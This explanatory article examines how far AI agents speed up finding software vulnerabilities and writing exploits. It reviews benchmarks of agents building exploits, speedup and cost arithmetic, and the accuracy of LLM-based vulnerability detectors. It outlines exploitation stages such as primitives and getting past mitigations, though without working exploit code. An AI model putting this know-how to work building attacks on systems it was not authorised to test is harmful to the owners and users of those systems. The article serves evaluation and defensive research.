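# How much AI speeds up finding software flaws and writing exploits: methods and evidence

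## What is an exploit, and what would count as developing one faster?

An exploit is an input or program that uses a flaw in software to get something the software should refuse, such as another user's files or the ability to run code on someone else's machine. The flaw is called a vulnerability, and many vulnerabilities never lead to an exploit. Criminals and intelligence services write exploits to break into computers. Defenders also write them, because a working exploit is usually enough to show that a flaw is serious.

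For a long time, a small number of specialists did this work. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the RAND Corporation, collected estimates that put the top tier at between 300 and 3,000 people. AI agents, meaning language models that work in a loop with tools such as a shell, a compiler and a debugger, can now do some of it. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gave agents two hours for each of 898 real vulnerabilities, and the strongest agent, running Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, produced working exploits for 157. Reports that AI has cut exploit development from weeks to hours are now common. Whether any of them is right depends on where the measured work began and ended, and which attempts were included in the average.

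### One flaw, from discovery to delivery

A hypothetical photo viewer, written in C, opens photo files that each contain a caption preceded by a number giving the caption's length. The viewer sets aside 64 bytes for the caption, then copies in however many bytes that number specifies. The programmer forgot to check that the number is 64 or less.

Someone first has to find this flaw. One way is static analysis, in which a person or a program examines the code without running it. Another is fuzzing, which means running the viewer on many generated files and watching for failures. A fuzzer usually needs a fuzz harness, a small program that feeds the generated files directly to the caption-reading code. An overlong caption may do no visible harm, because the extra bytes can land in unused memory, so testers often build the program with a sanitizer. This adds checks that stop the program at the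 first illegal memory access and report where it happened.

Sanitizers miss some flaws. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested AI agents on flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Some of those flaws are in V8's just-in-time compiler, which translates JavaScript into machine code while a page runs. These flaws usually cause the compiler to produce wrong machine code without an illegal memory access at that moment, so a sanitizer doesn't detect the mistake.

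Once a flaw is known, the attacker needs a way to trigger it on demand. In the photo viewer, a file with a caption of, say, 5,000 bytes causes a crash every time. Such a file is a proof of concept, or PoC. It is not yet an exploit, because all it does for the attacker is close the viewer. Ablon and Bogart say that many bug hunters who sell or report flaws stop here. They asked practitioners what share of crashes is useful for exploitation, and the answers ranged from under 1% to 50%. The practitioner who gave the highest figure credited a search method that finds few useless flaws. A large number of crashes is therefore weak evidence about exploits.

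The crash happens because the surplus bytes overwrite whatever is stored next to the caption in memory. Suppose that is the address from which the viewer fetches the photo's thumbnail. An attacker who chooses the surplus bytes then also chooses that address, and the viewer displays whatever memory it finds there. The ability to read chosen memory is an exploit primitive, a partial capability. The ability to write to chosen memory is another, and a full exploit usually combines several.

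*PrimSynth* (2026), a system that looks for primitives in Linux kernel flaws, adopts a distinction from earlier work between exploit strategies and exploit techniques. An exploit strategy is the method, particular to one flaw, that turns the flaw into a primitive. An exploit technique is a reusable way of turning one primitive into another, usually a more useful one. The distinction matters for speed because a developer who already knows a platform's techniques starts with part of the work done, and a language model that has read published techniques may do so too. In Lee and Brumley's study, the successful agents mostly adapted known techniques to the flaw they were given, though the study does not rule out that some runs relied on a remembered exploit.

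*Weird Machines as Insecure Compilation* (2019) describes a vulnerable program as containing a second, accidental computer, made up of behaviour that the programmer never intended. Writing an exploit amounts to programming that computer. This helps to explain why people estimate the work so badly. The computer's instructions are undocumented, so the exploit developer has to discover them before using them, and may find too few to build a working exploit.

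Modern systems also have defences, called mitigations, that make exploits harder to write. A stack canary is a secret value placed beside sensitive data, and the program checks that the value is intact before continuing. Address space layout randomisation, or ASLR, puts code and data at unpredictable addresses on every run, so an attacker who can redirect the program does not know where to send it. A sandbox limits what a program may do even after an attacker controls it. An attacker usually needs at least one more primitive to get past each mitigation. Mythos Preview produced its 157 exploits with the mitigations switched off, and it succeeded on only 45 when Wang and colleagues reran the solved tasks with standard mitigations on.

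An exploit that works once on its author's machine may fail on another with a different software version, load or language setting. Making it reliable can take longer than all the earlier work. Ablon and Bogart report that some developers test an exploit about a thousand times on each combination of version and configuration. In their data, the two exploits that took longest to develop took two years and two and a half years, in both cases because of the work needed to make them reliable.

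The last step is delivery. An attacker has to get the photo to someone who will open it, the exploit has to carry a payload useful to the attacker, and detection software has to miss it. Lee and Brumley deliberately leave all this out of their grading, and warn against reading their scores as a rate of real attacks.

Other papers divide the same work differently. *DoGNAVY-Exploit* (2026), an agent system modelled on the workflow of human experts, reproduces the vulnerability, finds primitives, and builds them into a chain. Lee and Brumley rank 16 capabilities in five tiers, from reaching the faulty line of code to running code of the attacker's choice. Their results show how much the success rate depends on the definition of success. In their main test, Claude Opus 4.7 triggered 24 of 41 flaws and built primitives inside the engine on 12, but it never ran code of its choice. Its success rate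 would be well over half if crashes counted, but zero if success required running code of its choice.

### Kinds of flaw, and who already knows about them

All of this depends on the photo viewer being written in C or a similar language. C and C++ are memory-unsafe, meaning that the programmer must keep every read and write within bounds. Managed languages such as Java, Python and JavaScript run on a support program, the runtime, which cleans up unused memory and checks those bounds, so the same mistake in Python would produce an error message.

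Programs in managed languages also have vulnerabilities, but these are mostly mistakes in how the program interprets input or decides what to allow. For example, a website might pass a visitor's text to its database, which then runs the text as a command. Or it might show an invoice to anyone who requests it by number, because the code doesn't check who is asking. Web frameworks, the ready-made libraries developers use to build sites, prevent many of these mistakes by handling database queries and logins in a standard way. The remaining mistakes tend to occur where a developer bypassed or misconfigured the framework, or in the framework itself, where one mistake affects every site built on it. Memory sanitizers don't detect these mistakes, because a missing permission check, for instance, doesn't break any rules about memory.

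Lee and Brumley treat exploiting a web flaw as essentially a single step, in which the data either comes out or doesn't. Some web attacks chain several flaws, but the contrast with attacks on memory holds in general. Ablon and Bogart likewise list command and database injection among the generally reliable types, and count flaws that depend on timing, or on the layout of the memory a program requests as it runs, as less reliable. An exploit for a web flaw may skip most of the middle stages, so its development time is a poor guide to how long a browser or kernel exploit takes. The division is less clear for language runtimes. V8 runs JavaScript, a managed language, but is itself written in C++, so an attack on a browser through JavaScript is still an attack on memory.

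The task also depends on how much other people know about the vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the software's maintainers, who have had zero days to fix it. (Usage varies; Ablon and Bogart count any vulnerability without a public fix, even if the vendor knows of it.) An N-day is a vulnerability that has been disclosed or fixed but is still present on machines whose owners have not updated them. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming public and users installing it.

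A public fix makes a flaw much easier to find, because comparing the old code with the new shows where the mistake was. *ExploitBench* gives agents the fix and a short description of the flaw, and all nine models reached the repaired code on at least 38 of the 41 flaws. The agents had almost no searching left to do. An attacker with an N-day is in much the same position, while one who wants a zero-day must find the flaw before exploiting it.

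### Faster than what?

Speedup is the baseline time divided by the time with AI. If a job used to take 30 days and now takes 3, the speedup is 10. Both times have to be for the same task, finished to the same standard, and anyone reporting a speedup has to say whose time the baseline is. Wang (2026) argues in *Between Spark and Silicon* that in chip design, where claims of AI speedup are also common, a ratio between then and now is undefined unless the thing delivered, its complexity, the staffing, the technology and the standard of acceptance are all reasonably comparable.

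Measurements of exploit development start and stop in different places.

| Measurement | What the developer starts with | What counts as finished |
|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart, human developers | A vulnerability they have just found | A fully functional exploit |
| Wang and colleagues, AI agents | A description, a PoC and the source code | Unauthorised code execution through the given flaw, within two hours |
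| Lee and Brumley, AI agents | A description and the fix, but no PoC | Code execution that works in three randomised rounds, within 300 turns |

The median time per exploit in the RAND data is 22 days, and Mythos Preview's successful runs in *ExploitGym* averaged 54.7 minutes, but these figures measure different things. The 22 days are calendar days, including nights and weekends, and end with an exploit meant for operational use. The 54.7 minutes are machine time and end with a single success against a program whose mitigations are off. Dividing the first figure by the second therefore gives a misleading speedup of about 580 times. The true ratio might also be large, but it can't be calculated from these figures.

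Four different quantities go by the name of speed in this field.

Development time is the working time from starting on a vulnerability to having a working exploit. Data on how long this takes people is hard to find. For the 159 exploits with usable dates in Ablon and Bogart's data, the time between discovery and completion ranged from 1 to 955 days, and was 31 days or less for 71% of them. These gaps can overstate working time, because a developer might set a flaw aside for months until some obstacle disappeared or a customer asked for it. They also exclude the search for the vulnerability, which interviewees said generally takes longer than writing the exploit.

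Elapsed (wall-clock) time can differ from the amount of work when agents are used, since one person can start many runs at once. Heelan's *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* describes a test on QuickJS, a small JavaScript interpreter. In the hardest task, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had to write a file to disk despite a long list of mitigations. The successful run took just over 3 hours and cost about $50. Four agents were running in parallel, so Heelan puts the true cost nearer $150. The 3-hour figure therefore shows how soon the exploit was ready but understates the total work.

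Cost per success is the amount spent on all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of successes. The same calculation can use hours of agent time instead of dollars.

Time to exploit is an industry statistic that measures the interval between a vulnerability's disclosure and either its first known exploitation or the first known exploit, depending on the publisher. The interval includes development time, but also the time before anyone took an interest in the vulnerability and the time before anyone noticed an attack. It can fall because attackers start sooner, even if they write exploits no faster, so published figures for it need to be treated separately from measurements of development speed.

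### When only one stage gets faster

Most speedup claims concern a single stage, usually the writing of the exploit, and the stages around it still take their time. The arithmetic for this is Amdahl's law, which comes from the study of parallel computers. Let f be the share of the original time that goes to the stage in question, and let s be the factor by which that stage gets faster. The other stages still take 1 − f of the old total, and the improved stage now takes f/s. The speedup of the whole, S, is the old total divided by the new one:

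S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If a 30-day project includes 12 days of writing the exploit, and AI makes the writing 10 times faster, then f is 0.4 and s is 10. The writing takes 1.2 days and the other work still takes 18, so the project takes 19.2 days and is about 1.56 times faster overall. Even if the writing took no time, the other 18 days would limit the overall speedup to about 1.67 times.

Where several stages improve by different factors, the formula extends easily. *One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (2026) gives the general version, in which w₁, w₂ and so on are the shares of the original time:

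S = 1 / (w₁/s₁ + w₂/s₂ + …)

Suppose 10 of the other 18 days go to finding the flaw and 8 to reliability and delivery. If AI makes finding the flaw 4 times faster and writing the exploit 10 times faster, but doesn't speed up reliability and delivery, the total falls from 30 days to 2.5 + 1.2 + 8, or 11.7 days. That is a speedup of about 2.6, and reliability and delivery now take more than two thirds of the total time.

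By this formula, the benefit of faster exploit writing depends on where the attacker starts. If finding a flaw takes longer than exploiting it, as the RAND interviewees said, then writing the exploit takes less than half the time of a zero-day project, and even instant writing would make the project less than twice as fast. An attacker who starts from a published fix skips most of the search, so writing takes a much larger share of the time, and doing it ten times faster might make the whole project almost ten times faster. The same model could therefore speed up N-day projects far more than zero-day projects, even if it is no better at writing N-day exploits.

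All this concerns one flaw passing through the stages in turn. A team that handles many flaws at once cares about throughput, the number finished per month, which the slowest stage limits. *Constraint Migration* (2026) models a cybersecurity pipeline this way and proves that throughput rises only if every stage that was holding it back gets faster. Suppose a team can write 5 exploits a month and test 5. If writing becomes ten times faster, the team still finishes 5 a month, and untested exploits pile up. Wang points out that in chip design, faster production can even make things worse, when it produces more candidates than the people and tools checking them can handle.

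### Failed runs and missing times

Agents often fail, and failures take time. Suppose an agent gets two hours per attempt and succeeds 20% of the time. Anyone who times only the successes will report a figure of two hours or less. But a success takes five attempts on average, so the price of one is about ten hours. (It is a little less if the winning run finishes early. With a winning run of one hour, the sum is four failures at two hours each plus one, or nine.)

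*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) applies the same rule to money. It defines the expected cost of a correct solution as the cost of one attempt divided by the probability of success. If that probability is zero, the cost is infinite, as it should be for a task the model cannot do.

In the *ExploitGym* results, the time and money spent per success are much higher when failed runs are included. Mythos Preview's successful runs averaged 54.7 minutes. Its average over all 898 tasks was 102.1 minutes, and it succeeded on 157 of them, so it used about 9.7 hours of agent time per success, more than ten times the average for successful runs alone. The difference in money can be even larger. Claude Opus 4.6's successful runs cost an average of $8.08, but it solved only 15 tasks, so its total spending came to about $1,300 per success. GPT-5.5 solved 120 tasks, and its successful runs cost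 an average of $23, compared with about $259 per success when all runs are counted.

These totals somewhat overstate what the agents would cost in practice. They cover all 898 vulnerabilities, some of which may not be exploitable by anyone. A sensible user would pay less by trying the promising flaws first and not spending two hours on every one.

Dividing cost by success rate also gives misleading results when tasks differ in difficulty, as exploitation tasks certainly do. *The Retry Tax* (Huang, 2026) gives an example in which half the tasks have a 90% chance of success per attempt and half have a 10% chance. One attempt at each task completes half of them, which is two attempts per success. Nine tenths of the remaining tasks are hard ones, so a second attempt at each raises completion only to 59%, and the average rises to about 2.5 attempts per success. Finishing every task would take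 between five and six attempts per task on average. If every task had a 50% chance instead, the average would stay at two attempts per success throughout.

Real records show the same pattern. Huang found that allowing one coding agent up to four attempts instead of one on each of 500 ordinary programming tasks raised its completion rate from 59.7% to 70.0% and the cost per completed task from $0.70 to $1.32. The additional tasks completed on the fourth attempt cost about $10 each. A low average cost for the first, easy successes therefore does not predict the cost of the next one.

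Reporting only the fastest of several runs distorts times in another way. Suppose three runs at the same task take 1, 4 and 7 hours. The reported time would be one hour, though the average is four and the total is twelve. If all three start together and stop when the first succeeds, one hour is the correct elapsed time, but the runs use three hours of agent time in total. Nobody can choose to do only the one-hour run, because nobody knows beforehand which run will be the fastest.

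Running attempts in parallel can, however, save both time and money when run times vary widely. *h1* (2026), a paper on automated theorem proving, gives the example of an attempt that has a 0.8 probability of succeeding for $1, a 0.1 probability of succeeding for $100, and a 0.1 probability of failing for $100. One attempt alone costs $20.80 on average. Running two side by side and stopping both at the first success lowers the average to $9.92, because at least one nearly always succeeds quickly, which ends any slow run. The example assumes that somebody can check a success immediately, which is often true for exploits. In Heelan's test, a script checked whether the forbidden action had happened.

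Selection also distorts comparisons between models, because a better model can have a longer average time simply by solving harder tasks. In *ExploitGym*, successful runs averaged 18.1 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6 and 54.7 for Mythos Preview, which makes the weaker model look three times faster. But Opus 4.6 solved 15 tasks, presumably easy ones, and Mythos Preview solved ten times as many. The average over all runs can mislead too. Claude Opus 4.7, which had 7 successes, averaged only 14.4 minutes over the whole benchmark because it often concluded early that a flaw was not exploitable and stopped.

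When an agent reaches a two-hour limit without solving a task, we learn only that it needs more than two hours. Statisticians call such a time censored. Leaving censored tasks out, or recording them as two hours, makes the agent look faster than it is. Suppose ten tasks have a two-hour limit, and an agent solves two of them in half an hour each and two more in an hour each. The average over the solved tasks is 45 minutes. If each of the six failures is entered as two hours, the average is 90 minutes. The true average is unknown and could be infinite, because the agent might never solve some of the tasks. The median can't be calculated either, since fewer than half the tasks have a solution time.

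Researchers who test fuzzers met this problem years ago and borrowed the solution from medicine, where some patients are still alive when a study ends. *Magma* (2020), a collection of known bugs for comparing fuzzers, repeats each trial ten times and estimates the probability that a bug is still undiscovered after a given number of hours. *Make out like a (Multi-Armed) Bandit* (2023) reports a restricted mean, which is the average time a bug stays undiscovered within a 72-hour limit, including trials that did not find it. In the ten-task example, the restricted mean is the 90 minutes, which is a sound figure as long as the two-hour limit is reported with it.

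Time limits affect the results. Wang and colleagues let two of the agents run for six hours instead of two. Opus 4.6 gained almost nothing after the first half hour, while Mythos Preview kept solving tasks well past two hours, with no clear levelling off. A longer limit would therefore raise Mythos Preview's number of successes but also its average time per success, so someone who looked only at the average might think it had become slower.

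Human baselines have the same weakness. The RAND median covers only finished exploits, not the flaws that developers gave up on. A speedup calculated from the average times of successful attempts can therefore be too high or too low, depending on whether the human or AI figures leave out more hard cases.

### How good is the evidence?

The evidence for claims about speed varies widely in strength. The five kinds below are ordered from the hardest to check and trust to the easiest, other things being equal. Often they aren't equal, and a careful account of a current model may be more useful than a rigorous trial of one that nobody uses any longer.

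1. An anecdote reports a success without saying how many attempts failed. It can establish that something is possible, but gives no rate and no reliable time.
2. In a developer's own test, the people who built the model or the agent choose the tasks, run them and report counts. Heelan's test belongs here, at the better end, since the code and the raw output are public and anyone can run it again.
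3. A benchmark with published transcripts has fixed tasks and a stated rule for success, and outsiders can read what the agents did, including the failures and the shortcuts. Lee and Brumley published transcripts for the publicly available models. Mythos Preview, which ran code of its choice on 18 of the 41 flaws, was not publicly available, so their most striking result is also harder to inspect.
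4. In a test by an outside body, an organisation with no stake in the model, such as a government AI security institute, chooses the tasks and runs them. The developer then no longer decides which results become public.
5. A randomised trial assigns people by lot to work with AI or without it, so that the baseline is part of the experiment. Such trials can surprise: one that Wang cites, with experienced programmers and the tools of early 2025, found that AI slowed them down.

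## How do learned models find flaws by reading code, and how accurate are they?

Finding a flaw generally takes longer than writing the exploit, so a tool that shortened the search could save more time than one that only wrote exploits. Many of the learned tools for finding flaws read source code without running it, and for some years their published scores looked excellent. Researchers then showed that a program could come close to those scores on two of the most popular tests just by counting words.

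### How a classifier scores a function

A function is a named block of code that does one job, such as copying the caption in the photo viewer. A vulnerability classifier takes the text of one function and returns a number between 0 and 1, with higher numbers meaning the function is more likely to be vulnerable. *Devign* (Zhou, Siow and colleagues, 2019) described one of the best-known early classifiers.

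The code must first be converted into a form that a neural network can process. The simplest form is a sequence of tokens, which are the names, symbols and numbers in the order they appear. Devign instead uses a graph in which each node is a piece of the function, such as a variable or a condition. The edges show how the pieces nest inside one another, which statements can run after others (control flow), where each variable's value comes from (data flow), and the order of the text. In the caption function, data-flow edges would connect the length in the file to the copying statement that uses it, and control-flow edges would show that no check comes between them.

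Each node starts as a list of numbers that encodes its text and type. In each of six rounds, the network updates every node's numbers using those of its neighbours, so information about the length can reach a copying statement several steps away. Further layers condense all the nodes into one score. Training adjusts the network to bring its scores closer to the labels on a set of functions, 1 for vulnerable and 0 for not.

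The labels come from past fixes. Programmers save each code change as a commit with a short message. Zhou and colleagues collected commits with security-related words in their messages from four large C projects, including the Linux kernel, and four security researchers picked out the ones that fixed a vulnerability. The team then labeled the earlier version of every function changed by those fixes as vulnerable. The researchers spent 600 hours on 48,687 commits, or about 44 seconds per commit.

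Finally, someone chooses a threshold, and the classifier flags every function that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more flaws but raises more false alarms. Later classifiers mostly replace the graph network with a language model already trained on large amounts of code, but the labels and the threshold work the same way.

### Why rare flaws make most alerts false

Suppose 100 of a program's 10,000 functions (1%) are vulnerable. A classifier detects 80% of the vulnerable functions and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It raises 80 correct alerts and 495 false ones (5% of 9,900), so only about 14% of its 575 alerts are correct. For half the alerts to be correct at the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.8%.

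Accuracy, the share of all functions labelled correctly, hides this problem. The classifier in the example is about 95% accurate, and a program that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate. Researchers therefore usually report the F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of alerts that are real) with recall R (the share of flaws detected):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 also depends heavily on how common flaws are in the test. The classifier in the example has an F1 of about 24%. If half the functions were vulnerable, its F1 would be about 86%, with the same detection and false-alarm rates.

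About 47% of the functions in Devign's data were vulnerable, which is far more than in real software. Devign's F1 was 73.26% on all four projects together and 84.97% on Linux alone, only about 9 and 4 points higher than a program that flagged every function would score. Zhou and colleagues also ran a more realistic test, in which 10% of the functions were vulnerable, and Devign's F1 fell to 27.25%. The best of the three conventional static analysers in that test reached 10.41%.

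### How the scores fell on cleaner data

The labels were a bigger problem. A commit that fixes a flaw often changes other functions too, for instance to pass along a new argument, and the usual labelling method marks all of them as vulnerable. In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) checked a sample from Devign's published data and judged only 24% of the "vulnerable" labels correct. They cite 25% for BigVul, another popular collection. They also found that 12.7% of the vulnerable functions in BigVul's test set had exact copies in its training set. Researchers had also split the data at random, so a classifier could be trained on later code and tested on earlier code.

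Ding and colleagues built a new collection, PrimeVul, to avoid these faults. They merged four older collections and removed duplicates, including functions that differed only in spacing. They labeled a function vulnerable only if it was the sole function the fix changed, or if the official description of the vulnerability pointed to it. They used the oldest 80% of the data for training, the next 10% for tuning and the newest 10% for testing. PrimeVul contains 6,968 vulnerable functions and 228,800 others. In hand checks, 86% to 92% of the vulnerable labels were correct, depending on the labeling rule.

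They then trained and tested five language models for code on the old and new data, with these F1 scores in percent:

| Model | Trained and tested on BigVul | Trained on BigVul, tested on PrimeVul | Trained and tested on PrimeVul |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5 | 64.93 | 5.82 | 19.70 |
| CodeBERT | 62.88 | 4.49 | 20.86 |
| UniXcoder | 65.46 | 1.94 | 21.43 |
| StarCoder2 | 68.26 | 3.09 | 18.05 |
| CodeGen2.5 | 67.30 | 1.91 | 19.61 |

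Vulnerable functions are somewhat rarer in PrimeVul than in BigVul, which accounts for part of the fall. But Ding and colleagues also ran a test that rarity can't affect. They gave the models pairs of functions, one vulnerable and the other its repaired version. StarCoder2 labelled both versions correctly in 35% of the BigVul pairs but only 2.3% of the PrimeVul pairs, even after training on PrimeVul. In 88% of the PrimeVul pairs, it labelled both versions harmless. When they set the threshold so that StarCoder2 wrongly flagged at most 0.5% of sound functions, it missed about 90% of the vulnerable ones. In the 10,000-function program, it would find about 10 of the 100 flaws and raise up to 50 false alarms.

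In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) argued that the task itself was badly posed. They found 81 papers on the subject in leading journals and conferences from 2020 to 2024, and 88% of them defined the task as deciding whether a single function, seen in isolation, was vulnerable. Often the function alone doesn't contain enough information to decide. For example, the caption function in the photo viewer is dangerous only if it can receive a length above 64, and another function may already have checked the length before calling it.

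Two of the researchers examined 300 functions labelled vulnerable, 100 from each of three popular collections, and judged that 151 were vulnerable. They put the share for Devign at 47%, about twice the estimate by Ding and colleagues, so even careful experts disagree about these labels. Identifying the vulnerability in each of the 151 required information from outside the function, usually about the functions that call it or the ones it calls. For 82 of 90 functions labelled secure, the two researchers could describe a surrounding program in which the function would be vulnerable.

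To see how classifiers had still scored well on these collections, Risse and colleagues trained a simple model on word counts alone, which carry no information about the order or structure of the code. Training and testing took 30 minutes on a laptop. The model reached an F1 of 86% on BigVul, where the best published system had 96%, and 62% on Devign, where the best had 68%. On the third collection, DiverseVul, it scored only 11% against 48%, so word counts don't explain every result. But the results on the other two mean that a high score on such a test can't establish that a classifier detects vulnerabilities. A single function can still be useful evidence despite the need for context, since a missing check is a good reason to look further.

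### Letting a language model name the sources and sinks

A static analyser can follow data through a whole program, including from one function to another, but experts must first list the sources and sinks by hand. A source is a place where outside data, such as the text of a web request, enters the program. A sink is an operation, such as running a system command, that becomes dangerous if outside data reaches it. The analyser reports every path from a source to a sink unless a step along the way makes the data harmless. When a list lacks a library function, the analyser misses the flaws that involve it.

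Li, Dutta and Naik (2024), in *IRIS*, gave the job of writing the lists to a language model. Their system handles one type of flaw at a time, in four stages:

1. CodeQL, GitHub's static analyser, lists the library functions that the program calls and the program's own public functions.
2. The language model labels those that could be sources or sinks for that type of flaw.
3. CodeQL traces the paths from these sources to these sinks.
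4. The model receives each path along with the surrounding code, and judges whether it is a real problem or a false alarm.

CWE-Bench-Java, a dataset built to test IRIS, contains 120 known vulnerabilities in 120 real Java projects averaging 300,000 lines of code. CodeQL alone detected 27 of them, and IRIS with GPT-4 detected 55. Replacing GPT-4's list of sinks with CodeQL's reduced IRIS's detections to 36, and replacing its list of sources instead reduced them to 24. IRIS also found four previously unknown vulnerabilities in current versions of 30 projects.

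On average, 85% of the paths it reported in a project were counted as false alarms because they missed the known flaw, compared with 90% for CodeQL. That count also treats any other real flaw as a false alarm, so Li, Dutta and Naik inspected 50 alerts by hand. They judged that 27 could plausibly give an attacker an opening, which is a weaker standard than a confirmed vulnerability.

*QLCoder* (2025) gives the model a larger role by having it write whole CodeQL queries instead of filling in lists. *Less Is More* (2026), which compares such designs, notes that QLCoder achieved its 53.4% success rate on CWE-Bench-Java with restrictions on the agent, and that results got worse when the agent could compile and run queries without limit. QLCoder wrote a successful query for 31 of 48 path traversal flaws, in which outside data determines which file a program opens. It succeeded on only 2 of 10 flaws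 across five categories that concern logins and permissions, perhaps because a missing permission check may leave no suspicious path to trace.

An independent test suggests that the basic idea behind IRIS is sound. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, gave several tools a complete list of the functions that reserve and release memory in each project. The detection rate for memory leaks rose from 6% to 56% for CodeQL, from 68% to 90% for OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and from 80% to 96% for Anthropic's Claude Code. All of them had evidently been missing leaks because they lacked knowledge about a project's own functions.

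### What replaced the single-function test

Researchers have since changed the tests in several ways, often in combination. Pair tests like the one in PrimeVul have become common. They guard against a weakness of F1, which is that a model can score well by flagging everything. If half the functions in a test are vulnerable, doing so gives an F1 of 67% but gets no pairs right. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026) documents this weakness across many papers. In one example, GPT-4o had an F1 of about 66% on a test called JitVul but labelled only 1% of the pairs correctly.

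Other tests give the model the whole project. *DREA* (2026) introduces 100 pairs of vulnerable and repaired Python code with their full repositories, and checks whether the model's reasoning matches the documented flaw. *VulnGym* (2026) requires an agent to explore a project and show, with evidence from the code, how data gets from an entry point to the unsafe operation, so a correct label with the wrong reasoning earns no credit.

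Scores on PrimeVul's pairs have risen from a low start. GPT-4 got 12.9% of them right in 2024, below the 25% expected from random guessing on each function, because it so often gave both versions the same label. *SBVUL* (2026) reports 42% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, or 84 of 200 pairs, and cites 18.6% and 33.8% for earlier systems built on GPT-4o. A more lenient rule ignores an alarm on the repaired version unless the explanation points to the flaw that was fixed. Under that rule, the models scored between 27% and 75.5%. Many of the apparent mistakes were therefore alarms about something else in the repaired function, which may or may not have been a real problem.

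For whole projects, the most useful comparison is the one by Li, Jiang and colleagues, because they had not built any of the tools they tested. They used 265 known vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java, of which 105 came from CWE-Bench-Java. Adding up their results for those 105 gives the following:

| Tool | Flaws detected, of 105 | Alerts | Share of alerts matching a known flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
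| CodeQL | 17 | 211 | 8% |
| IRIS with GPT-4 | 43 | 801 | 5% |
| IRIS with GPT-5.4 | 33 | 443 | 7% |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 60 | 117 | 51% |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82 | 275 | 30% |

IRIS with GPT-4 again found at least twice as many flaws as CodeQL, so the original result holds up. A newer model made IRIS more selective but no better at detection, presumably because the fixed sequence of steps limits what the model can do. The general-purpose agents, which can search a codebase in any way, did much better than both IRIS and CodeQL. These flaws were public before the agents' models finished training, so memorization may have contributed to some detections. Both of those models are already out of date, and current ones may well do better.

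Li, Jiang and colleagues also ran the tools on 24 current projects and modules where nobody knew in advance which flaws existed. Codex raised only 44 alerts, of which 9 were false, while Claude Code raised 131, of which 103 were false. About 98% of the alerts from IRIS with GPT-4 were false. Codex itself classified the alerts as real or false, including its own, which could have biased these figures in its favour. The researchers checked 621 of its classifications by hand and agreed with 94%, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out such a bias.

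### Running the program to check an alert

An alert may be wrong, but a proof-of-concept input (PoC) can confirm it. If running the program on the PoC causes a crash or a sanitizer report at the flagged place, the flaw is real. Checks in other functions don't rule it out, because the input has already passed through them.

That holds only if the input enters the program where an attacker's input would. Calling the caption function directly with a length of 5,000 would crash it even if the photo viewer checks every length before calling that function.

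Suppose an agent tries to build a PoC for each of the 575 alerts in the earlier example and succeeds for 60 of the 80 real flaws. The developers receive 60 correct reports. The other 515 alerts still include 20 real flaws, and the failed attempts don't show which ones. Risse and colleagues point out that a triggering input can prove that a vulnerability is present, but in practice there is no way to be certain that one is absent.

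Agents have become good at confirming a flaw by reproducing it when the flaw is known to exist. *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026) reports that Claude Code running the model GLM-5.3 succeeds on 84.5% of the tasks in CyberGym, a benchmark in which agents must reproduce real vulnerabilities. Checking a classifier's output is harder, because most of the flaws the agent tries to reproduce don't exist.

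A crash also confirms only the flaws that cause crashes. Suppose a website shows one customer's invoice to another. To confirm that flaw by running the site, someone must first write down the rule that customers may see only their own invoices, then test for violations. Zhou and colleagues similarly say that design errors are hard to detect by reading code without knowing what the designers intended. They also list race conditions, flaws that appear only when two operations overlap in time, as a difficult case. A correct PoC for a race condition may fail on most runs and look like a false alarm.

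### How much time does this save?

Nearly all these studies measure accuracy, and a better F1 score can't be converted into hours. Some report machine time. In Li, Jiang and colleagues' tests on current projects, the average time per project was 13 minutes for Claude Code, 15 for Codex, 21 for CodeQL and 36 for IRIS with GPT-5.4. One agent system, LLMDFA, needed about 33 hours with GPT-4. These times cover the scan but not triage, the work of checking the reported flaws.

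Triage can take far longer than the scan. The same researchers spent more than 150 hours examining 355 alerts by hand, or about 25 minutes each, though that time included classifying the causes of the errors. At 20 minutes per alert, checking the 575 alerts in the example would take about 192 hours.

Language models can filter out many of those false alarms. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), a study at one company, found that the best technique removed 94% to 98% of false alarms. The models took 2.1 to 109.5 seconds per alert, depending on the model and method, compared with 10 to 20 minutes for a person. That makes them about 5 to 570 times faster, but this range leaves out the time people still spend checking the remaining alerts. If a filter removed 95% of the 495 false alarms and kept every real flaw, people would have 105 alerts left to check. That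 would take 35 hours, about 5.5 times faster than checking every alert.

A filter that also wrongly discarded eight real flaws would cut triage time further, to 32 hours. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), reviewing earlier work, notes that coding agents used as filters can remove most false alarms but may also suppress real vulnerabilities. A triage time therefore means little without a count of the real flaws lost.

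Only a few studies have reported how long people take with different tools, and their results are modest or hard to interpret:

- In *LLM-Driven Adaptive Source-Sink Identification and False Positive Mitigation for Static Analysis* (2025), 12 professional developers took 29.1 seconds per alert with a system that used a language model and 42.3 seconds with an ordinary analyser. That is a speedup of about 1.45.
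- *LLM-Driven SAST-Genius* (2025) reports that false alarms fell from 225 to 20 and that average triage time fell by 91%. The fall in false alarms is also 91%. The paper presents the two as separate results, but they would match in this way if someone had calculated the time saved from the number of alerts.
- *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (2026) compared two versions of a system that explains alerts, with 24 participants. They averaged 5.1 minutes per alert with the old version and 4.7 with the new one, a difference small enough to be chance. The researchers had to reconstruct the times from session transcripts, and the study has no group working without explanations.

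The human times in these studies range from 29 seconds to 25 minutes per alert, so the people can't all have been doing the same task. Someone who dismisses an alert at a glance finishes much sooner than someone who traces the data through the program, but may miss more real flaws. None of the three studies timed the whole search, from opening an unfamiliar codebase to confirming a vulnerability in it.

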